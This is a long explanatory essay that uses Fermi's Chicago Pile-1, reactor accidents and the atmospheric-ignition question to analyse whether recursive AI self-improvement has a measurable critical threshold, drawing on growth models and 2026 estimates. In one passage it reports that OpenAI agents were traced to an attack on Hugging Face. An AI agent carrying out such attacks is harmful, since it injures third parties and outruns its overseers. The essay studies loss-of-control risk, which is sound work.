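A subcritical pile with a steady source S settles at S/(1 − k) neutrons, so it multiplies the source by M = 1/(1 − k). M rises without limit as k approaches 1, which makes it awkward to extrapolate. Its reciprocal, 1/M = 1 − k, falls to zero at the threshold.

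The readings in this table are invented. The source alone produces 100 counts a minute, and the builders keep adding layers.

| Layers | Counts per minute | M | 1/M | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20 | 167 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 250 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 500 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 45 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 48 | 2,500 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The counts rise faster and faster, but they don't show at which layer they will grow without limit. However, 1/M falls by 0.02 with each layer, so it will reach zero at layer 50. The builders could have worked this out at layer 30, when k was only 0.6.

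Fermi's neutrons came from the uranium itself, so the source grew with the pile. Every night his team left an indium foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured its activity, A. If k for an infinitely large pile had been exactly 1, A would have grown in proportion to R², the square of the pile's effective radius. Fermi therefore tracked R²/A, which would have stayed constant in that case but falls to zero at the threshold in a pile that can go critical.

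The table below gives some of his readings. The last column gives the point where a straight line through each reading and the one above it reaches zero.

| Layers | A (counts per minute) | R²/A | Forecast of critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 29 | 221 | 229 | 49 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

Fermi drew a curve through all his readings and found that it reached zero at about the 56th layer. The straight-line forecasts all come out too early, which is the safe direction, but a badly placed detector can make such forecasts too late. Builders therefore take readings more often as they approach criticality.

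Yudkowsky wrote in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that Fermi calculated k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. The calculation was accurate, but it depended on readings from the half-built pile. The forecast from the test piles was less accurate. Fermi concluded that its value for k was 0.003 or 0.004 too low, about half the distance from critical to prompt critical. This error is one reason the pile went critical well before the planned 75 layers.

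Fermi's figures also allow a rough estimate of how reactive the complete sphere would have been. Leakage lowers k by about L²π²/R², where L² is about 690 cm². Increasing R from the actual pile's 355 cm to about 390 cm would have raised k to about 1.009 with every absorber out, which is past prompt critical. Cadmium could have held the reaction down, but a builder who trusted the original design and took no readings would have had a much more dangerous pile than he expected.

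### The controls and the run

Well before adding the layer that would make the pile critical, the team put cadmium strips into it. They took the strips out once a day to check their progress, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Any one strip was enough to keep the finished pile subcritical. This hand-operated system had ten rods, according to University of Chicago Magazine.

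The pile also had two safety rods, which weights would pull in if a catch released them. Any of three neutron detectors could trigger the release, and the rods took about two seconds to go in. A motor-driven rod for regulating the reaction took 20 seconds.

On the day of the run, the team added cruder precautions. One emergency rod hung from a rope, and the physicist Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope. Three men waited above the pile, ready to pour a cadmium solution over it. Hilberry later said he had felt silly: "We all knew the scientific work would be all right" (Argonne National Laboratory, *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*).

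The crew laid the 57th layer on the evening of December 1. Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, who led the building crews, were certain that the pile would run if they pulled out the control rods. They had agreed not to start it without Fermi, so they locked the rods and waited for morning.

The next day Fermi had the team withdraw all but one of the cadmium rods, which George Weil moved by hand. At 10:37 Weil pulled it out until 13 feet remained in the pile. The counters sped up. Fermi pointed to a spot on the chart and said the line would level off there, and it did. Weil pulled the rod out another foot, then another six inches, then further. Each time Fermi correctly predicted where the reading would settle.

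Shortly after 11:35 an automatic rod crashed into the pile. The reaction was still subcritical, but someone had set the rod's trip point too low. Fermi then sent everyone to lunch.

They resumed at two o'clock. At 3:25 Weil pulled the rod out another foot, and Fermi told Compton that the line would now keep climbing. Fermi used a slide rule to check that the count was growing at a constant rate instead of levelling off, and after several minutes he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

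By the usual account, the pile ran for 28 minutes. It reached about half a watt, with k at 1.0006, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical*. In that account, Fermi ended the run by ordering the emergency rod back in. But Fermi wrote in his own report that the automatic safety device ended it, tripping at the set level and pulling in the safety rods.

Judging by Fermi's figures, the final run at Chicago Pile-1 probably multiplied the reaction by less than 200. By his formula, half a watt corresponds to about 2.2 million counts a minute on a foil at the centre, and the pile had already produced 12,400 at the 54th layer, when it was further from critical. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* gives a much higher figure of about 16,000, the result of doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes. But a footnote in DOE's history puts criticality later, at 3:36, which leaves only 17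 minutes.

The two-minute doubling time may be a mix-up. Fermi gave two minutes as the pile's "relaxation time" with the cadmium out, which normally means the time to grow by a factor of 2.718. The doubling time would then be about 83 seconds, consistent with the delayed-neutron formula for a k of 1.0006.

Ten days later the team raised the pile's power to about 200 watts. They stopped there to keep radiation outside the building at a safe level.

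### The decision to build it in Chicago

Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago project, had planned to build the pile in the Argonne Forest, about 25 miles southwest of the city. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Production Reactor (Pile) Design* quotes him as explaining that the hazards there "would be minimized". But by late October the construction workers were on strike, according to UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*, and Fermi suggested using the university's disused sports field instead.

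Compton checked Fermi's calculations himself. He expected the power to take some minutes to double, which would leave "ample time for adjustments". He did not ask permission from the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins, or from General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project. Compton later wrote that Hutchins, who had trained as a lawyer, could not have judged the hazards and could only have said no, and that "this answer would have been wrong."

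The project's executive committee was alarmed when it found out. Groves and a group of scientists including Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer spent several days satisfying themselves that the danger was small, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, reportedly turned white at the news, though *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* does not make clear when he heard it.

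The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission later called the choice of site a gamble. Compton had reason to take it because he believed that Germany might be ahead and that delay could lose the war. But he had also promised a chain reaction by January 1, 1943, and he did not consult the people who could have refused, so the independent check happened only because others discovered what he was doing.

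### Understanding or small steps?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* in the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that the pile lacked modern safeguards such as a containment building, inspectors and a thick rulebook, and that high-school dropouts stacked the bricks. They argue that it did no harm because Fermi understood the reaction, and that no amount of visible safety procedure could have replaced that understanding.

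Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that Fermi was sure to be right. As the neutrons multiplied, some unknown effect might have pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could drop in more cadmium. Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that far exceeded its predicted yield, shows that physicists do meet such surprises. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to condemn the experiment, partly because the worst outcome would have been an abandoned Chicago, and humanity would have survived.

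Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine the same pile without Fermi. One character in their dialogue reasons that if the bricks warm each other, there must be a dangerous threshold somewhere. The other refuses to stop adding bricks because scientists can't agree where the threshold is. The first replies that this disagreement is a reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in this position and understand AI far less than Fermi understood chain reactions.

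The same history can also support the iterative approach. The team moved in small steps, checked their instruments after each one and could undo it immediately. The U.S. Department of Energy's history says that the theory of controlling chain reactions was "still poorly understood", which was why they needed an experimental pile. The test piles gave a value of k that was too low, and measurements during construction corrected it. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* is right about the missing rulebooks, but the pile had several independent ways to shut down.

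But the steps were useful only because the team had a theory. Someone who knew nothing about neutrons would have seen the counts go from 1,360 to 4,400 to 12,400 and could have guessed that something was about to happen. He would have had no reason to plot R²/A and could not have used it to predict that the pile would go critical at the 56th layer. The Chicago team relied on both understanding and caution, so the episode can't show which mattered more.

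### The 0.65% margin

According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a reactor that goes 0.65% past the critical point explodes. A uranium-235 reactor does become prompt critical at about that point, but power reactors have a somewhat narrower margin because they build up plutonium as they run.

But a prompt-critical reactor does not always explode, as the TRIGA research reactors show. Other prompt-critical reactors have burst from steam pressure, which can kill people and spread radioactive material but is far less powerful than a nuclear bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore exaggerate when they describe 0.65% as the margin between a reactor and a nuclear explosion.

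They also credit Fermi with declining to pull the rod out further once k reached 1.0006, but k had that value only when all the cadmium was already out. By the rough estimate used above, each of the last layers added about 0.001 to k, and the pile would have needed five or six more layers to become prompt critical. Fermi showed restraint by stopping construction one layer past the threshold. After that, a mistake with the rods could not have made the pile prompt critical unless something unforeseen had raised k.

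### Hanford

DuPont built the first large reactor, the B Reactor at Hanford in Washington State, to make plutonium, and operators started it in September 1944. After some hours at high power, its output fell to zero. Nobody had predicted this, and k should have been high enough to keep the reactor running. Hours later the output recovered, then fell again.

The cause was xenon-135, which forms after fission and absorbs neutrons more strongly than any other known substance. It decays with a half-life of about nine hours, which is why the reactor recovered. Fermi's pile could not have revealed the problem at half a watt or 200 watts, because xenon builds up enough to matter only at much higher power. DuPont's engineers had given the reactor about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. Filling them raised k enough to overcome the xenon.

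Hanford is good evidence for the iterative approach. The physicists' understanding failed, but the reactor's spare capacity and slow response let them recover. They were also lucky that xenon lowers k, which shut the reactor down. The effect that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine would have raised k.

### Four accidents

On August 21, 1945, the physicist Harry Daghlian was alone at the Los Alamos laboratory, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a ball of plutonium. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the metal, which raised k. Like Fermi, he was watching a counter, and it showed that adding the brick in his hand would take the assembly past critical. As he pulled the brick away, he dropped it onto the stack. He knocked it off almost at once, but the radiation killed him 25 days later.

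Nine months later Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same plutonium and using a screwdriver to keep it from closing. The screwdriver slipped and the assembly became prompt critical. Slotin died nine days later. He was an expert, and Fermi's report lists him in the group that built the instruments and controls for the Chicago pile. Alvin Graves, one of the three men who had waited above that pile with the cadmium solution, was standing beside Slotin during the accident and survived.

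Daghlian and Slotin both understood the physics, and Daghlian even had a correct warning, but their method made a slip of the hand lethal. Gravity brought their assemblies together when they lost their grip, whereas it pulled Fermi's safety rods into the pile and stopped the reaction when someone released them. After the two accidents, Los Alamos stopped assembling critical masses by hand and moved the work to remotely controlled machines.

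SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, had a similar weakness. On January 3, 1961, three men were reconnecting its control rods during a shutdown. The job required one of them to lift the central rod about four inches, but for reasons that remain unknown it came up about twenty. This made the reactor prompt critical. Its power reached nearly 20,000 megawatts within a few thousandths of a second, and the steam explosion destroyed the reactor and killed all three men. Like the Chicago pile, where one strip left in place was enough to prevent a reaction, SL-1 depended heavily on a single rod, and its designers knew this.

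At Chernobyl, on April 26, 1986, operators were preparing a test at low power. Xenon had built up in the core, and they had pulled out most of the control rods to keep the reaction going. In that state, any extra boiling of the cooling water raised k. When they pressed the emergency button, the rods needed nearly 20 seconds to go in fully, ten times as long as Fermi's. Graphite sections at the rods' lower ends also pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so the emergency shutdown at first raised k further. Engineers had seen this effect at another reactor of the same type in 1983, but the operators did not know how dangerous it could be.

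These accidents suggest that understanding isn't enough, but they don't show that people can do without it. All four happened after physicists had worked out the theory of chain reactions, so none of them shows what happens when no one has an adequate theory, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

### What made the approach work

Fermi's approach succeeded under four conditions: he had a control he could adjust finely, warning that the threshold was near, a reaction slow enough for its operators to respond to, and a way to undo each step. The accidents happened where at least one was missing. AI development partly meets some of these conditions.

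Fermi could control the reaction very finely. With one of the cadmium strips a centimetre from its critical position, the reaction took about four hours to grow or shrink by a factor of 2.718, which implies a change in k of only about six millionths. Operators could hold the power steady by occasionally moving a rod a centimetre or two, mostly to make up for changes in air pressure. AI developers can also control how much computing power they use in training, which tools they give a model and how many people may use it, but nobody can say how far a given change in any of these moves a system towards a dangerous ability.

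How quickly people would have to intervene depends on what the AI is doing. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so developers have time to stop it. A model that acts on its own can do harm in seconds, and people may notice late. OpenAI says it did not trace the July 11–13, 2026, attack on the AI company Hugging Face to its own agents until July 20. Recursive self-improvement could also give developers less time to intervene during development.

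At Chicago, Fermi's team could reverse a step by pushing a strip back in. Developers can do something similar with a model that runs only on their own computers, by switching it off or going back to an earlier version. But they can't recall a model once others have copied it, or undo what it has already done.

Early warning is the condition that AI development is furthest from meeting. By the 29th layer, Fermi could estimate from his readings that the pile would reach the threshold around the 49th, which was too low but close enough to be useful. AI developers track many measures of what their systems can do, but nobody has shown that any of them reaches a known value when self-improvement takes off or when people lose control. Without such a measure, developers may have a working control and plenty of time to use it, but not know when they should.

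## Whether AI has a threshold that can be calculated

Economists have a model of research that contains a quantity similar to the neutron multiplication factor k once AI does the research. Its threshold is also 1, and several groups have tried to estimate from data whether AI is above or below it.

### The growth model

In the model, software capability S measures how efficiently software uses computing power, or compute. S doubles when better algorithms halve the compute needed to train an AI to a given standard. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

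The economist Charles Jones published the underlying model in 1995. If L is research effort and c is a constant, then

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some work. If ideas get harder to find as a field advances, the exponent β is above 0, and growth slows when the number of researchers is fixed. In industries from farming to chipmaking, firms have had to keep adding researchers to hold growth steady.

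Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S and the growth rate varies as S^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

This r measures the returns to research effort, as the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. When research is automated, doubling capability also doubles effort. So r is roughly the number of further doublings that each doubling leads to, which makes it the counterpart of k.

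If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.072, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% more time than the last. In this table, the first doubling always takes six months.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.0 years | 5.0 years | 3.7 years |
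| Time for twenty doublings (about a million-fold) | 20.9 years | 10.0 years | 5.6 years |
| Length of the next doubling after that | 24 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| Time to reach infinity | never | never | 7.5 years |

The cases r = 1.2 and r = 0.8 are hard to tell apart early on, although they later diverge widely. The second doubling takes 5.6 months at r = 1.2 and 6.4 months at r = 0.8, and current estimates of how fast software is improving differ by much more than that.

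In this model, the amount of AI labour grows but its quality does not. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also put their research effort into becoming more intelligent.

### What happens on each side of the threshold

In a pile with k below 1 and no outside source of neutrons, the chain reaction dies out, whereas software with r below 1 keeps improving, but more and more slowly, because developers keep the algorithms they have already found. At r = 1, software improves exponentially, just as neutrons multiply exponentially in a supercritical pile. Above r = 1, software improves faster than exponentially, which has no equivalent in a pile with a constant k.

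As in the simplest models of self-improvement, making the AI more capable doesn't raise r. But r can change as easy discoveries run out or a new training method makes more of them possible.

The stock of chips also grows, which acts like a neutron source. If it grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of software eventually settles at g × r/(1 − r). Software then grows at the same rate as the chips when r = 0.5, at four times their rate when r = 0.8, and at nine times their rate when r = 0.9.

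Software can still improve quickly in these subcritical cases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, that growth would gradually raise the rate of software improvement from about threefold a year, one common estimate of the current rate, to almost 120-fold a year. The rate would reach about elevenfold after two and a half years. Something would probably interfere long before it reached 120-fold, but an AI industry with r at 0.8 could still advance much faster than its overseers could follow, so r = 1 is not the line between safe and dangerous.

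### Infinity and the time it takes to go round the loop

Ord attributes the infinity in the table to the equation's assumption that each improvement speeds up research instantly. In practice, someone first has to train a new model or build new chips. Ord calls this delay the generation time, a term he borrows partly from chain reactions.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and each trip round the loop adds the square of its current value. In the continuous version of this rule, capability reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each trip takes one unit, capability has only reached 2 by then, and the next four trips take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. It grows much faster than exponentially but always stays finite.

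Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case where they do. If AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, and then run twice as fast themselves, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to shrink like this indefinitely, since at some point a training run or a chip factory can't go any faster.

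His result matters more to mathematicians than to people trying to control an AI, because a rise from 1 to 3.3 million in five steps would be enough to overwhelm its developers. The generation time is still worth knowing, because it is how long the developers have between steps.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a quantity that resembles k more closely than r does. He asks what becomes of a small extra gain in AI capability. The gain makes later research more productive, by an amount that he calls a. Only a fraction χ of this benefit survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. Meanwhile research gets harder at a rate σ. The "recursive reproduction number" is

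R = χ × a/σ

When R is above 1, a small gain grows from one system to the next, and when R is below 1, it fades.

In the simplest version of this model, more money or more researchers speed up progress without changing R, because they also use up the easy ideas faster. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that R is above 1. Progress can also be slow when R is only a little above 1, because a gain can't grow faster than ln R/τ, however hard people work, where τ is the delay before the gain feeds back. The same formula gives the growth rate of the neutrons in a pile, with the generation time in place of τ. With a delay of six months, a gain would take at least about six years to double if R were 1.06, but could double in two and a half months if R were 5.3.

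Burtsev ran the model with different strengths of feedback. He set it up so that AI without feedback would take 24 years to match people across a broad range of tasks, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), and another 72 years to reach a much higher level, which he calls artificial superintelligence (ASI). In each run with feedback, R rises at first, as more of AI's contribution reaches the next system, and then falls as ideas run out.

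| Highest value of R | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback that never comes near the threshold still shortens the total by 22 years. In the run where R peaks at 1.06, it falls back below 1 well before AGI, but the progress made in the meantime is permanent. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and has no direct measurements of them, so the table is not a forecast. It does show that R can pass 1 without any visible break. Control depends mostly on how far R rises above 1 and how long it stays there.

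He also shows that a group of laboratories can be supercritical even if none of them is supercritical alone. If each gain at either of two laboratories leads to 0.8 further gains in the same laboratory and 0.3 in the other, together they have an R of 1.1. Real AI laboratories exchange a lot through publications, software and staff who change jobs.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers need records of how fast research effort grew and how fast software improved as a result. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the two possible outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", terms taken from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In a foom, a given proportional improvement in software leads to a larger proportional improvement in what AI researchers produce next, while in a fizzle it leads to a smaller one.

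Software research does not seem to accelerate by itself when humans do all of it. Cunningham and colleagues report that historical studies, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought (2025), do not find that better software makes further discoveries so much easier that a team of constant size would speed up. Any acceleration has to come from software doing research, and the evidence on that is much less clear.

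*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are wide and fall on both sides of it. Ho and Whitfill also see big problems in the data, because the available measures of effort and progress are both very imperfect.

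Research effort, for example, is hard to measure from outside a company. Outsiders can sometimes count a company's employees, but not how many of them do research. They know even less about how the company divides its spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much is spent on running the models.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1 from the figures they have. They assume software efficiency triples each year. Staff numbers and the supply of compute have also roughly tripled each year, so effort and efficiency have doubled at the same rate. The estimate doesn't support either side, because it falls at the threshold and its inputs are rough.

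People outside the field can easily miss how rough these inputs are. Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) uses r to forecast the size of an explosion. A commenter objected that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that readers would take the formal presentation as evidence. The objection is fair, but forecasters without a model would usually still be guessing, and with one they can at least see which guesses matter.

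### Whether compute would hold the loop back

In the growth model, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort. But AI research consists largely of experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and that the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model.

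If AI adds many researchers but the number of chips for experiments stays fixed, the effect on research depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. Suppose research depends equally on both, and AI multiplies the number of researchers by 100.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 (thought replaces experiments easily) | 30-fold |
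| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 (thought replaces experiments poorly) | 2-fold |

In the last row, even infinitely many researchers would only double the output, so an explosion would stall almost as soon as it began, no matter how favourable λ and β looked beforehand.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity by fitting two versions of the standard formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. It is unclear whether experiments must grow along with the models they are meant to improve. If they must, a fixed stock of chips allows fewer useful tests as models get larger.

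Laboratories could settle much of this by randomly assigning different amounts of staff and compute to teams, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected almost no extra progress from twice the researchers, their answers would match the bottom row of the table.

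Compute may also be a bottleneck because better algorithms may need large training runs to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. If this is inherent to algorithms, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep discovering better methods but gain little from them, because it would lack the compute to use them. But developers have had more and more compute, so they may have looked for methods that suit large runs. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that suit the compute they had, and we can't tell from the historical record how many they would find.

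AI might also speed up only part of the work. The routines that run calculations on a chip are easy to test, so an AI can try many versions and keep the best. But if those routines already run at half their maximum efficiency, perfecting them only doubles their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such gains to come in spurts that end when the part AI can't improve limits further progress. A new model architecture might have more room for improvement, but it takes much longer to test.

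### The readings of 2026

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues use a version of the threshold that also applies to partly automated research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. In their loop, better software raises a model's score, models with higher scores make researchers more productive, and more productive research improves the software again at a rate given by r.

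One estimate based on Epoch AI's data is that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. To reach the threshold of r = 1, where each doubling leads to another, each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

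Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not shown that AI made programmers faster, and an influential one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

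This is equivalent to a k of 0.56. One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points. At 9% per point, that raises productivity by 48%, or a little over half a doubling. A pile with that k would multiply its source by only 2.3.

The true figure could easily be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers do not speed up the experiments they are waiting for. In a METR survey of technical workers, respondents estimated their own gain at 1.4-fold to twofold. Using those numbers for the same 16 points gives k between 0.14 and 0.28.

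But k could also be higher, because the estimate depends heavily on how fast software improves. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate and use the threefold one. Substituting the others and changing nothing else gives these values of k.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | k for the whole loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (first stage of training, small models) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
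| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, largest models) | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (first stage of training) | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 | 1.18 |

The last row puts AI past the threshold already. That result is unreliable because research effort has probably grown more than threefold in the period the tenfold estimate covers, which would bring r back down. But since one published figure can reverse the conclusion, these estimates are not yet precise enough to show whether AI has passed the threshold.

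An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the first eight points each raised productivity by about 3.4% and the last eight by 15%, the total gain would still be fourfold, and the loop would now be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (July 2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

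A second estimate of the middle link comes from the studies that Cunningham and colleagues use, in which one extra point of ECI is equivalent to running roughly 15% to 30% more copies of a model. The benefit depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI models. If a point is equivalent to 30% more copies, a laboratory would have to spend about half its budget this way to pass the threshold, and if it is equivalent to only 15%, even the entire budget would not quite be enough.

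Laboratories don't publish this share, and Cunningham and colleagues suspect that it is still low. A low share is hard to reconcile with the 9% estimate, which would require a share between 29% and 58%. Either engineers overstate how much AI helps them, or the exchange rate between better models and more copies is out of date. The share is certainly rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less.

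None of these values of k includes the effect of money. More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which are used to produce more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues show how to add this loop to the threshold but have not yet estimated it. The loop's gains arrive late, like the delayed neutrons in a reactor, because data centres take a long time to build. AI could already be supercritical with this loop included and subcritical without it. Local opposition to data centres might weaken the loop. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

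### Thresholds that companies declare

AI companies also set their own thresholds to decide when to tighten safeguards. OpenAI has a "Critical" level of hacking ability, and Anthropic has a threshold for AI research at a doubling of the pace of progress. These thresholds may be sensible, but an AI does not start to behave differently when it crosses one, whereas a pile does at k = 1, whether or not anyone has defined k. OpenAI's Critical level also does not refer to a self-sustaining loop, and a model could reach it without contributing anything to AI research.

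Anthropic's threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, is more relevant, but it doesn't coincide with r = 1 either. In the example with r = 1.2, the pace doubles only after ten doublings of software capability, which takes 3.7 years. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's safety report, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling. This is good evidence that no explosion is under way, but weak evidence that r is below 1. The pace might also double at a company where r is 0.5 if it bought far more chips.

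### Whether anything would give warning

Fermi located his threshold while still below it by plotting a quantity that fell to zero there. The growth model has a quantity that looks similar. Once AI does all the research and growth is steady, 1 − r equals the growth rate of compute divided by the combined growth rates of compute and software. But this ratio stays above zero as long as compute is growing, even if r is 1.2. If AI has just taken over the research, and compute is growing 3.3-fold a year and software threefold, the ratio is 0.52, which gives an estimate of 0.48 for r regardless of its true value. The estimate becomes accurate only after years of steady growth, and above the threshold growth never becomes steady. Fermi's straight-line forecasts put the threshold too early, whereas this method would put it too late.

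The measures that companies publish today show AI taking over more of the research work, but they don't measure r. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research its models lead. The company has also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time. The growth model's formula applies once research is fully automated, and with r at 0.8, that research would still slow down on a fixed stock of chips.

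This also applies to forecasts of automation. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In August 2025, METR surveyed forecasters about acceleration itself, asking whether effective compute, which combines chips and software, would grow three times as fast by 2029. Experts gave a median chance of 20%, and people with a record of accurate forecasts gave 8%. Both forecasts could be right, because the successor might be no easier to improve.

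A laboratory could get a better warning by measuring the middle link directly. It could give each new model to some research teams at random, leave the others with the old one, and compare their progress. Gains of 5%, then 8%, then 12% per point of ECI would show the loop getting stronger while it was still subcritical. Cunningham and colleagues ask for such a trial, along with figures on spending and the compute behind recent models.

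The laboratory would still need to know what value to watch for. With r at 1, the threshold is a gain of 15% per point, but it ranges from 7% to 42% across the estimates for software progress. Even an accurate measurement would cover only the laboratory's own research. If Burtsev is right about shared improvements, every laboratory could truthfully report a k below 1 while the industry's k was above 1, so somebody would have to combine their figures.

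## The calculation that the atmosphere would not ignite

Atmospheric ignition also has a threshold, but it depends on heat instead of neutrons. In hot enough air, nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, and fusion releases more heat. If a patch of air gained heat this way faster than it lost it, the reaction could spread. The bomb physicists could not approach this threshold in steps, as Fermi had approached his, so they compared the gains and losses on paper.

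### From Teller's question to the Trinity test

Edward Teller, a physicist who had studied fusion in stars in the 1930s, raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere at a secret meeting of theorists in Berkeley in 1942. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the group considered the fusion of nitrogen nuclei with each other and with hydrogen from water vapour. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to see Arthur Compton, an authority on how hot gases radiate away their energy. Compton drove him to a lake in Michigan, where they could talk privately. In Compton's later account, retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Oppenheimer also feared that the hydrogen in the oceans might ignite.

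Hans Bethe, who had worked out how stars get energy from hydrogen, looked at the problem while Oppenheimer was away. In an interview in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding it "just incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would penetrate each other and react. He thought Teller was convinced very quickly, and so was Oppenheimer on his return. Compton remembered less certainty, writing in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer had concluded that more experiments were needed. Both accounts may be right, since Bethe's estimate relied on theory and nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

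Physicists did some of this checking during the war. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher describes secret accelerator experiments at the University of Notre Dame on energy losses through radiation and says they confirmed Compton's estimates. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the theoretical problem to Emil Konopinski. The two apparently wrote a report in 1943, but it remains unpublished, and outsiders know of it only from references elsewhere.

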